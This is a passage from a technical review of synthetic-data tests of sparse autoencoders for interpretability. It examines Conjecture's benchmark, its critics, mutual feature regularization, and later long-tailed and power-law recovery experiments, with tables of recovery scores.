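This tolerance is partly due to MMCS, which doesn't penalize surplus latents. An SAE with 4,096 latents could have 3,584 useless ones and still score 1, and Conjecture said that it would probably look for a better metric. The result does show that surplus latents didn't stop the SAE from finding the true directions, but not that someone who didn't already know those directions could tell which latents matched them.

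The slow decline in MMCS may come from an avoidable design choice. Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger L1 coefficients, which appeared as a diagonal line in Conjecture's plots. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, could see no reason for this and asked whether the loss was being divided by the dictionary size. It was. Conjecture had penalised the average latent value instead of the sum:

loss = reconstruction error + α·(|z₁| + … + |z_L|) / L

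Doubling L therefore halves the penalty on each active latent. An SAE with 4,096 latents and a coefficient of 0.1 has the same penalty per active latent as one with 512 latents and a coefficient of 0.0125, which is below the range that worked. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, also posted in June 2023, removed the division. The diagonal disappeared, and the same coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later called the division a silly mistake that had made good settings harder to find.

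Conjecture did not vary the decay rate or the strength of the correlations, so its main experiments can't show whether either made recovery harder. One experiment in the appendix used equal frequencies and no correlations. It tested denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct activations from noisy copies. These also recovered the features, usually with a very slightly lower MMCS than SAEs trained without noise. But the experiment changed the training method as well as the data, so it can't isolate the effect of the frequencies.

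### Choosing settings without the true features

Conjecture knew the true features in the synthetic data, so it could find the right L1 coefficient and dictionary size. It then looked for signs of a good setting that could also be observed in a language model, and used the synthetic data to check whether those signs identified the right values.

One sign was the number of dead latents, latents that had not fired over a long run of recent batches. On the synthetic data, they appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, but almost never in dictionaries with 512 latents or fewer. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty that still produced no dead latents fell within the range where recovery was best.

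Conjecture also looked at how the losses changed as the L1 coefficient increased. The reconstruction loss stayed roughly flat over a range of coefficients, then jumped. The L1 loss also had a flat stretch, then dropped to zero when every latent switched off. MMCS was high where both losses were flat. The losses were less useful for finding the dictionary size. Conjecture standardised the logarithms of the two losses and plotted their sum. Steiner criticised this plot, and Sharkey agreed that it would be better to look at each loss separately.

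The third method compared each SAE's dictionary with larger ones, computing MMCS against them instead of the true features. The argument was that two SAEs that have both found the true features must agree, whereas two that haven't can be wrong in different ways. An SAE with too few latents has to merge features or leave some out, so it will agree less with a larger one. If both are too large, they have spare latents that died pointing in arbitrary directions and don't match. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller SAE is the right size, and on the synthetic data it did.

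The argument assumes that SAEs make different mistakes. If two features always fire together, all the SAEs can merge them and agree on the same wrong direction. Conjecture's dataset could hardly reveal this problem because its features fire almost independently.

### Different plots for a language model

Conjecture then applied the same methods to a language model with six layers and 31 million parameters, which it had trained on Wikipedia text. The SAEs used activations from the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The plots didn't look like those from the synthetic data, which suggests that the synthetic data wasn't a good imitation of the model's activations.

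Even the largest dictionaries for the model's second layer had no dead latents, and the combined loss plot had no clear peaks. Dictionaries of different sizes agreed with each other much less than they had on the synthetic data, although there was a faint region of higher agreement. None of the three methods gave a dictionary size that Conjecture could trust.

If the lack of dead latents meant that the dictionaries were still too small, the model had more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space, or about 390 per dimension. Conjecture called the evidence for this very weak, and Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people had read too much into it. Latents may also survive because training stops too early, a possibility the authors raised to explain an odd result in the model's first layer. In that case, the number of dead latents would be a poor guide to the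 number of features.

They gave several possible reasons for the mismatch. Some concerned the SAEs, which might have been too small or not trained for long enough. The others concerned the data:

- A real feature might not have one exact direction. Adding a little random variation to each direction could imitate this.
- Real activations might contain background noise, and the synthetic ones had none.
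- MLP activations are mostly positive, but random directions on a sphere have as many negative entries as positive ones.
- The synthetic data had only twice as many features as dimensions.
- The correlations or the differences in frequency might have been unrealistic. In particular, the frequencies might have varied too little.

The list is useful as a set of hypotheses, since most of these properties can be added to the generator one at a time. Conjecture did not test any of them in the post.

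### Objections to the synthetic features

In a comment, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that all the synthetic features have the same scale, since each has a direction of length 1 and a strength between 0 and 1. Features in a real network may not share a scale. Sharkey agreed that there was no principled reason for the uniform scale and suggested making the strengths decay as well.

When all features have the same scale, a feature's share of the variance depends only on its frequency. Here, the most common feature contributes about 160 times as much variance as the rarest. In a real network, a rare feature might be strong enough to find easily, or a common one weak enough to miss.

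Steiner and Tom Lieberum both thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few. Lieberum suggested that the resulting lack of strong interference might explain much of the mismatch with the language model. Sharkey had not considered this, and replied that strong interference was clearly the right regime for real networks.

The number of features is not the main thing that determines the interference, though. Suppose an encoder measures a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. Each other active feature adds its strength times the cosine between the two directions. The mean squared strength is 1/3 and the mean squared cosine is 1/256, so five active features produce interference with a standard deviation of about

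√(5 × 1/3 × 1/256) ≈ 0.08

The interference is fairly mild compared with an active feature's average strength of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the total number of features, so the typical interference would be the same with 5,000 random directions and still only five active, although each feature would have closer neighbours and an SAE would have more directions to learn. Reducing the dimensions from 256 to 64 would double the interference to 0.16, and activating more features at once would also raise it.

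Greenblatt also asked why Conjecture had placed the features by hand instead of training a small network to compress them, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and using the arrangement the network learned. Sharkey replied that such networks spread their features out as far as possible, and that random points in 256 dimensions are spread out roughly as far, without the need to train another large matrix.

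This reply is doubtful for the numbers Conjecture chose. The best way to spread 512 points over a sphere in 256 dimensions is to put one at each end of 256 perpendicular axes, so that no two directions have a positive cosine. With random points, each direction has a nearest neighbour at a cosine of about 0.19. Lieberum also said that a trained network would probably produce these opposite pairs at this ratio of directions to dimensions, but noted that Conjecture's random directions would not contain them. In a later comment, Sharkey conceded that random directions might be less natural than learned ones, though it was unclear whether this mattered for these experiments.

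Greenblatt's most ambitious suggestion was to train a network to compute with known features in superposition, and then run an SAE on its activations. Sharkey liked this as a middle ground between synthetic data and a language model, because the features would still be known, but training would determine how the network represented them.

More broadly, Lieberum complained that Conjecture hadn't explained its assumptions. If Conjecture doesn't state which real distribution the data should imitate, it is hard to tell which assumption failed. Lieberum suggested starting with the distribution of the model's MLP activations. Sharkey had avoided assumptions specific to MLPs because the method should also work elsewhere in a network, but agreed to look at the distribution if the work continued.

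### Closer agreement on tiny models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the mismatch in early 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. They changed the synthetic data to have eight times as many features as dimensions (512 features in 64 dimensions) and replaced exponential decay with a power law. They also trained a far smaller language model, whose MLP activations also had 64 dimensions.

This time the plots for the synthetic data and the language model were much more similar. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, which presented the slides in April 2023, attributed the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained SAEs. It very tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label, including one that fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

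The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The authors had changed the ratio of features to dimensions, the frequency law and the language model at once, and any of these changes could have brought the plots closer together. In particular, the new synthetic data addressed two of the objections to the old data. The update therefore can't show whether a power law is more realistic than exponential decay.

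The replication on small transformers, which used a model with 128-dimensional MLP activations, found mixed evidence of undertraining. Agreement between dictionaries rose with more training, but so slowly that it was unclear whether the SAEs would ever agree fully.

The replicators also looked at the similarity scores of individual latents, as Lieberum had asked Conjecture to do. Some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, and the rest were about as similar to their closest match as random directions would be. Most latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a close counterpart. A 2,048-latent dictionary had more such latents in total, but most of its latents had no close counterpart, and many of those never fired.

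MMCS is an average, so it can fall as the dictionary grows even while the SAE finds more reproducible directions, because the number of useless latents grows faster. Conjecture's low agreement scores on its language model may have had the same cause, so they don't show that its SAEs found nothing. The distribution of scores is more informative than the mean, on both synthetic data and real activations.

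### Marks and colleagues' grouped version

Other researchers reused Conjecture's settings. For example, *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024) trained SAEs on correlated and uncorrelated versions of a dataset with 512 features in 256 dimensions, a decay of 0.99 and five active features. It also tried simpler methods and found principal and independent component analysis unsuitable because they returned combinations of the most frequent features.

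Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the 512 features, the 256 dimensions, the decay of 0.99 and the strengths between 0 and 1, but introduced correlation differently, by dividing the features into 12 groups. They describe building each activation by choosing one group at random and then three features within it, with common features more likely to be chosen.

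This gives three active features per sample, but the paper gives the number as 36. Taking three features from each of the 12 groups would give 36. These two procedures produce very different data, as a calculation that ignores the decay within groups shows:

| | Three features from one group | Three features from every group |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 3 | 36 |
| Average firing probability | 0.6% | 7% |
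| Two features in the same group | together about 8 times as often as chance | together about 0.7 times as often as chance |
| Two features in different groups | never together | together as often as chance |

If only one group is active, the features in it are strongly correlated, as Marks and colleagues intended. If every group contributes three features, an active feature leaves only two places for the rest of its group. Features in the same group then fire together less often than independent features would, so their correlation is negative instead of positive.

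The decay also has much less effect than in Conjecture's dataset, even though the decay parameter is the same. Splitting the 512 features equally among 12 groups gives about 43 per group. If each group is equally likely to be chosen, or if every group contributes three features, the decay affects only the choice within a group. The most common feature then fires about 1/0.99⁴² ≈ 1.5 times as often as the rarest, compared with about 170 times under Conjecture's rule. Marks and colleagues released their code, so anyone reusing the dataset can take the sampling rule from there.

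They used the data to test whether latents that two SAEs both learn are more likely to match true features, which is the idea behind Conjecture's comparison of dictionaries. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 512 latents and 36 active at a time, on 100 million samples. For each latent, they measured how similar it was to its match in the other SAE and to the closest true feature. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.625, so latents with a closer match in the other SAE tended to be closer to a true feature.

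An important exception was a cluster of latents that were very similar in both SAEs but not similar to any true feature, so the SAEs had made the same mistake. These latents rarely fired. An SAE had either about 15 of them or about 5, depending on its random starting weights. Marks and colleagues could identify the worse starting points early in training, often within 100 steps, because some latents were consistently inactive. Restarting those SAEs with new weights raised the correlation to 0.668.

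They combined these restarts with a penalty for disagreement and called the method mutual feature regularization (MFR). The penalty for a pair of SAEs is α(1 − MMCS), where MMCS measures how similar their learned directions are and α sets the penalty's weight. With more than two SAEs, the penalty is averaged over all pairs. On the synthetic data, SAEs trained with MFR had a higher MMCS with the true features than an ordinary SAE did, and the cluster of shared mistakes disappeared.

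This is evidence that MFR helps on this dataset, but the penalty also weakens the test that motivated it. Agreement between independently trained SAEs can be some evidence that their latents are correct, but SAEs trained to agree will agree more even where they are wrong. The sampling rule is also uncertain. If only three features were active in each sample, SAEs with 36 active latents had 33 too many, which might explain some of the latents that matched no true feature.

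Marks and colleagues then tested MFR on GPT-2 Small. They trained five ordinary SAEs and five with MFR on the outputs of its first MLP layer, using 2 million tokens and between 6 and 30 active latents. With 6 active latents, MFR lowered the reconstruction loss from 0.00160 to 0.00132. The paper reports a 21% improvement, which is the reduction as a share of the lower loss. As a share of the ordinary SAE's loss, the reduction is 17.5%. The benefit shrank as more latents were active, and MFR made reconstruction worse with 24 or 30. The pattern was similar for recordings of electrical brain activity, but the gains were smaller.

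They also replaced the layer's output with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted text. MFR improved the result at all five settings, by 3.5% to 8.6% on the paper's measure. But GPT-2's loss rose from 3.12 to between 9.4 and 10.1 with the MFR reconstructions, and to between 9.7 and 10.8 with those from ordinary SAEs. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Both kinds of SAE had therefore lost most of the information the model needs to predict text, so the comparison is weak evidence that MFR finds more of a language model's features.

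## Long-tailed frequencies without correlation

The Conjecture dataset and its successors left open how much uneven frequencies affect recovery. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in 2026 with two versions of a dataset that differ only in the features' firing probabilities. All features fire independently in both versions.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The dataset has 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues chose this ratio of 32 features per dimension because earlier synthetic tests typically used about 2, whereas SAEs for language models often have between 32 and 256 latents per dimension. The strength of an active feature follows a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, as Choi and colleagues specify in later work that uses the same strengths with larger dictionaries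 in more dimensions, the average strength is 1.03 and the average squared strength is 1.13.

In one version, every feature fires with probability 0.00625, which gives an L0 of 3,200 × 0.00625 = 20. In the other, the probabilities are log-uniform between a = 10^−5.5 and b = 10^−1.2. The mean of a log-uniform distribution is

(b − a) / ln(b/a) = (0.0631 − 0.000003) / 9.90 ≈ 0.00637

so the expected L0 is 3,200 × 0.00637 ≈ 20.4. The two versions are therefore about equally sparse, although one random draw of the probabilities could easily move the L0 by 0.7 in either direction.

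Log-uniform probabilities decay exponentially with rank, so each tenfold range of probability contains about 744 features. The most common feature fires in about 6% of samples, the median one in 0.045%, and the rarest in about 3 samples per million.

The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the size and sparsity of the synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8. A match that close would not happen by chance, because the best of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.34.

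### TopK and the other designs

| SAE design | Recovered, equal probabilities | Recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU had an explained variance of about 0.67 when features had equal probabilities and 0.71 when the probabilities were long-tailed. On the long-tailed data, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively frequent features. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more mid-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

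The long tail made recovery much worse for TopK but better for the other three designs, which had found almost nothing when all features were equally common. Those three probably improved because the most common features in the long-tailed data fire ten times as often as any feature in the equal version. Uneven frequencies therefore make some features easier to find and most harder.

TopK's success is odd because it always uses exactly 20 latents, while the number of active features varies across samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can adapt to this variation but did far worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler mechanism may be more stable on this data, but they don't test this.

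### A random dictionary could reconstruct as well

An SAE that found only 3 of the 3,200 features still had an explained variance of 0.67. The data contain no noise, so the true dictionary with the right strengths would score 1. A dictionary unrelated to the true features can also score well because the data have only 100 dimensions.

We can split 3,200 new random directions into 20 groups of 160. The best of 160 random directions has a cosine of about 0.26 with any given activation, so subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 7% of the squared length. Repeating this on the remainder with each of the other 19 groups leaves 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23 of the original squared length, which is an explained variance of about 0.77 with 20 active latents.

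An SAE can't search step by step like this, because its encoder selects all the latents in one pass. But the calculation shows that an explained variance of 0.67 on this dataset is not evidence that the learned directions are correct, so the result is less paradoxical than it seems.

### What a rare feature adds to the loss

If an SAE leaves out one feature and reconstructs everything else perfectly, it minimizes its expected squared error by adding that feature's average contribution to every sample through the decoder bias. That error is then the feature's variance, which for these strengths is 1.13p − 1.06p² at firing probability p. The variances of all the features in the long-tailed data add up to about 22.4.

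| Feature | Fires per million samples | Added loss if missed | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 63,100 | 0.067 | 0.3% |
| Rank 297 | 25,200 | 0.028 | 0.12% |
| Median | 447 | 0.00051 | 0.002% |
| Rarest | 3 | 0.0000036 | 0.00002% |

Missing the most common feature lowers explained variance about 130 times as much as missing the median one, and almost 19,000 times as much as missing the rarest. The rarer half of the dictionary, 1,600 features, contributes only 0.7% of the variance, so an SAE could miss all of them and still have an explained variance of 0.993.

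If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, the features it missed account for only about 1.5% of the variance, so recovering them would have improved reconstruction very little. The other designs left much more of the variance unexplained. The 297 most common features contribute about 59% of the variance, so even perfect reconstruction of those alone wouldn't reach 0.71. The SAE must have captured some of the rest by using latents in ways that don't correspond to the true features.

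Representing a feature that contributes little to the loss would still lower the loss slightly, so its small contribution doesn't by itself explain why an SAE with enough latents leaves it out. But when active latents are limited, a spare latent may lower the loss more by representing a pair of common features. Such a latent represents both features while using only one active latent, which leaves room for another. The two most common features fire together by chance in about 0.4% of samples, and 72% of features fire less often than that. Any two of the 297 most common features fire together more often than the median feature fires.

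Rare features are also slow to learn. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that, for an isolated feature, the average gradient on its decoder direction is proportional to its firing probability. For the same error in direction, a rarer feature therefore gets a smaller average correction. If the most frequent feature fires *k* times as often as the rarest, then with plain gradient descent the slowest direction takes at least *k* times as long to learn as the fastest. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, *k* is about 20,000.

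Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In a simplified analysis of power-law frequencies, Vafaii and colleagues find that Adam can at best reduce the imbalance to the square root of the frequency ratio. If the same holds for log-uniform frequencies, a factor of about 140 would remain.

BeFOND, an alternative to SAEs, corrects the updates for how often features fire and replaces the encoder with a repeated search for each activation. On the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the SAEs it was compared with. BeFOND changes both the search and the learning rule, so the improvement can't be attributed to the frequency correction alone. The result does suggest that some failures on rare features come from how SAEs are trained, and that a different method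 could avoid them.

### Close to the limit of sparse recovery

One objection is that no method could reasonably be expected to recover so many features from 100 dimensions. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rule of thumb. To find which k of m known directions are active, an efficient algorithm needs a number of dimensions on the order of

k·ln(m/k) = 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 101.5

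The rule leaves out a constant factor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of dimensions in synthetic data and found that recovery changed sharply at about twice k·ln(m/k). For Korznikov and colleagues' data, that would be about 203 dimensions. The constant may differ for their data, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew strengths uniformly between 0 and 1, but 100 dimensions is probably below the limit and at best near it.

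The active features can still be identified in principle. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so two different combinations of up to 50 features can't produce the same activation. An exhaustive search with the true dictionary would find the right combination, but it would have to check an enormous number of them.

A one-pass encoder has a much harder time. Suppose it already has all the true directions, takes the dot product of the activation with each, and keeps the 20 largest. The other active features add interference with a standard deviation of

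√(20 × 1.13 × 1/100) ≈ 0.48

to every dot product, compared with an average strength of 1.03. In Conjecture's dataset, the interference was only 0.08 against an average strength of 0.5. Here there are also about 3,180 inactive features, and some will have large dot products by chance. On average, about 13 of the 20 largest belong to inactive features. Better encoder weights would help little because the directions crowd the space almost evenly.

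This makes TopK's 99.9% more impressive, but the score measures only directions, so TopK's latents could still often fire when their features are absent. These mistakes involve different features in different samples, so they may average out while the SAE learns its directions.

Korznikov and colleagues' dataset also seems more crowded than the language-model activations they studied. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 dimensions, again 32 latents per dimension. If the model had as many features as one of these SAEs has latents, with 160 active at a time to match the SAE's L0, the rule would give 160 × ln(73,728/160) ≈ 981 dimensions, less than half of those available. The synthetic data would need about 240 dimensions to be equally crowded. Matching the number of features per dimension doesn't make the two equally crowded, because 20 active features in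 100 dimensions is a much higher density than 160 in 2,304. The true number of features in Gemma is unknown, so this doesn't show that its features are recoverable.

### How far the objection goes

When all features are equally likely to be active, TopK's result counters the objection. The rule of thumb is about finding the active features when the dictionary is known, but Korznikov and colleagues measured whether the SAE learned the dictionary. TopK learned nearly all of it from the same activations as the other designs, with the same number of latents and target L0, so their failure must come from the SAEs or their training. The result also shows that at least one SAE design can recover features in such a crowded space.

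Vafaii and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. They prove that when features overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single projection of the activation can't generally give the exact probability that a feature is present. Evidence for one feature should count for less when another feature explains it, and how much less depends on the rest of the activation. The proof covers JumpReLU, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK, where whether a latent fires depends on all the others. The results divide the SAEs the same way, but the theorem doesn't show that TopK will do better. BatchTopK latents also compete during training, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

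TopK's success did not carry over to the long-tailed data, where it missed 57% of the features. The missing features fire less often than they did in the equal version. Crowding is a poor explanation for the misses, because the most common 1,376 features (43%) account for almost 99% of firings. For those features alone, the rule gives 85 dimensions instead of 101.5, so a typical sample should be slightly easier to decode than one from the equal version. The experiment doesn't establish whether more training would find the missing features or whether the SAE would keep using its latents for something else.

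Barin-Pacela and colleagues provide evidence from less crowded data. One of their datasets has 100 features in 47 dimensions, with up to 10 features active at once. That is about twice the 23 dimensions that the rule gives. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for the active features and updating the directions, reached a coefficient MCC of about 0.98 with 1,000 training samples. SAEs did not match this even with more data.

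They also kept the learned directions but replaced the SAE encoders with a separate search for each sample. Recovery hardly improved, whereas the same search with the true directions worked almost perfectly, so the main problem was the learned dictionary. TopK again stood out, as only its dictionary was a clearly useful starting point for classical dictionary learning. Classical learning wasn't a general solution, though, because with 5,000 features its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

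*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse. It draws on theory and on experiments with data like that of Elhage and colleagues. Each rare feature in Korznikov and colleagues' data is extremely sparse on its own, but it appears alongside about 20 others, so it doesn't meet this condition in any useful sense.

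### A narrower claim and a second dataset

In the abstract of their paper's February 2026 version, Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and conclude that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. TopK's results appear only in an appendix. Their ICML 2026 abstract is more careful and fits the evidence much better. In it, they report 7–9% recovery for three of four SAE designs and conclude that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

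A later version also reports results for the same four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which includes correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK had an MMCS of 0.64 and an explained variance of 0.90. The others had an MMCS between 0.31 and 0.44 and an explained variance between 0.77 and 0.84. With 100 active latents, TopK's MMCS rose to 0.83, while the others had values between 0.38 and 0.50.

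TopK's advantage therefore isn't limited to one dataset. Despite the case against it, explained variance may still help to compare SAEs of equal sparsity on the same data, since with 20 active latents it ranked the four designs in the same order as MMCS. But an explained variance of 0.84 accompanied an MMCS of only 0.44.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset lacks correlations, but argue that realistic dependencies are unlikely to help SAEs that fail without them. The benchmark can't show whether they are right, because it differs from their dataset in many ways besides correlation.

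### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines: one with fixed random decoder directions, one with fixed random encoder directions, and a "soft-frozen" one whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, the best baseline scored close to the trained SAE at predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72), and on automated interpretability. The best baseline was further behind in reconstruction (explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85) and in predicting concepts from five latents (0.80 against 0.85).

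No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The 0.69 for predicting concepts comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 at changing facts. The 0.73 for changing facts comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 at predicting concepts. Taking the best of the three baselines for each metric overstates how well any one of them performs.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions almost certainly cannot match a given feature exactly. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still reach about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about a feature without passing the 0.8 cutoff from the synthetic test.

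Even so, the two experiments together give good reason not to treat the usual scores as proof that an SAE's features are correct. But neither shows what share of a language model's features an SAE recovers. The 7–9% figure applies to one unusually crowded dataset, and the recovered share can't be calculated for the real activations because their true features are unknown.

For the same reason, the frozen baselines can't show that TopK's success was an artefact of synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest it was, because frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma. But if those scores can't distinguish good directions from random ones, the trained TopK SAE may still have learned the right directions.

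## Varying the power-law exponent and the number of features

Korznikov and colleagues compared one flat set of frequencies with one long-tailed set, using so many features per dimension that most SAE designs recovered very little. With only two datasets, they couldn't determine where recovery starts to fail. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues varied the power-law exponent and the number of features separately, with fewer features per dimension. They created 16 settings, all with features that fire independently.

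### Sixteen settings

Each activation has 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 Small. The dictionary has 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 features, or between 4 and 16 per dimension. Their directions are random, and their strengths follow the same distribution as in Korznikov and colleagues' data. The feature with rank r fires with probability

p_r = min(1, C·r^(−α))

where α is 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 60 before the cap at 1 applies. With 12,288 features, the formula gives these frequencies:

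| Exponent α | Commonest | Rank 100 | Median | Rarest | Firings of the rarest per million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.49% | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.7% | 0.35% | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 4.5% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 100% | 6.0% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 490 |

The cap changes the data most at α = 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12,288 is about 9.99, so C = 60/9.99 ≈ 6.004. Without the cap, the formula would give the most common feature a probability of 6.004 and the sixth a probability of 1.0007. With the cap, the top six features fire in every sample, and the true L0 is about 51 instead of 60.

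A feature that is always on isn't sparse, and an SAE can put its average contribution into the decoder bias, which leaves only the variation in the feature's strength. The variance of that strength is about 0.07, the same as the total variance of a feature that fires in 6.5% of samples. By this measure, the six most common features are no easier to find than the one at rank 93. They also fire more often than any latent in the GPT-2 Small measurements, where the densest latents fire on about 40% of tokens.

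In Choi and colleagues' data, the rarest feature appears in about 490 of the million samples, and each SAE was trained on five passes through them. This tail is fairly mild compared with Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, where the rarest feature fires about three times per million samples.

The space isn't very crowded either. The threshold that fitted Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions for k active features out of m, is about 470 for 60 active features out of 3,072 and about 640 for 60 out of 12,288. Both are below 768, so with equal frequencies, a search that knows the true directions should succeed at every dictionary size. Any failure is therefore more likely to come from learning the directions.

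### Recovery across the grid

Choi and colleagues tested six SAE designs, each with one latent per feature: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, MP-SAE and iSAE. MP-SAE picks its latents one at a time. iSAE is a TopK variant that allows negative latent values and discourages dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction. The table shows MCC for directions, averaged over three training runs. Random directions would score about 0.13 or 0.14.

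| Features | α | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE | iSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 6,144 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
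| 6,144 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 6,144 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 9,216 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 9,216 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 9,216 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 12,288 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
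| 12,288 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 12,288 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

When all features are equally common, recovery drops sharply as the dictionary grows. TopK's recovery falls from 0.81 with 6,144 features to 0.23 with 9,216. Each of those 9,216 features still fires about 6,500 times in the training data, so rarity can't explain the drop.

Choi and colleagues conclude that recovery declines as the dictionary grows and the tail lengthens. A longer tail does lower recovery in the smallest dictionary, but in the largest, TopK's score doubles from 0.18 to 0.36 as α rises from 0 to 1, and BatchTopK, Matryoshka and iSAE also improve. Korznikov and colleagues also found that a long tail helped three of four designs in their crowded dataset.

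The likely reason is that, when the power law is steep, an SAE can learn some of the most common features and ignore the rest, which is easier than learning them all. With 12,288 features and α = 1, the thousand most common features account for about 71% of all firings, compared with 8% when frequencies are equal. An SAE would score 0.36 if it learned a quarter of the features perfectly and matched the others no better than chance, but a moderate match for every feature would give the same average.

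The best design also depends on the exponent. At α = 0 and 0.5, the ReLU SAE matches or beats TopK at every dictionary size, but at 0.7 and 1 it is always worse. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK did best, but they didn't include the ReLU design in that comparison. With ReLU included, their finding doesn't generalise to all frequency curves.

Some of the ReLU SAE's failure at α = 1 may be due to poor optimisation. Its explained variance there is negative at all four sizes, from −0.07 to −0.38. Always outputting the average activation would give an explained variance of 0 and incur no L1 penalty, so these SAEs were probably far from minimising their own loss. TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and iSAE were also at a slight disadvantage at α = 1, because Choi and colleagues reported the best result from k = 60, 90 and 120, and even 60 is above the true L0.

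### One encoder pass or a search for every sample

An SAE's encoder is a shortcut. Given a dictionary W, the best sparse code for an activation x is the z that minimises

½‖x − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_L|)

An SAE's encoder only approximates this search in a single pass. The resulting loss in quality is the amortisation gap, as in the example with three features in a plane. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can't do this, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the true codes can be recovered.

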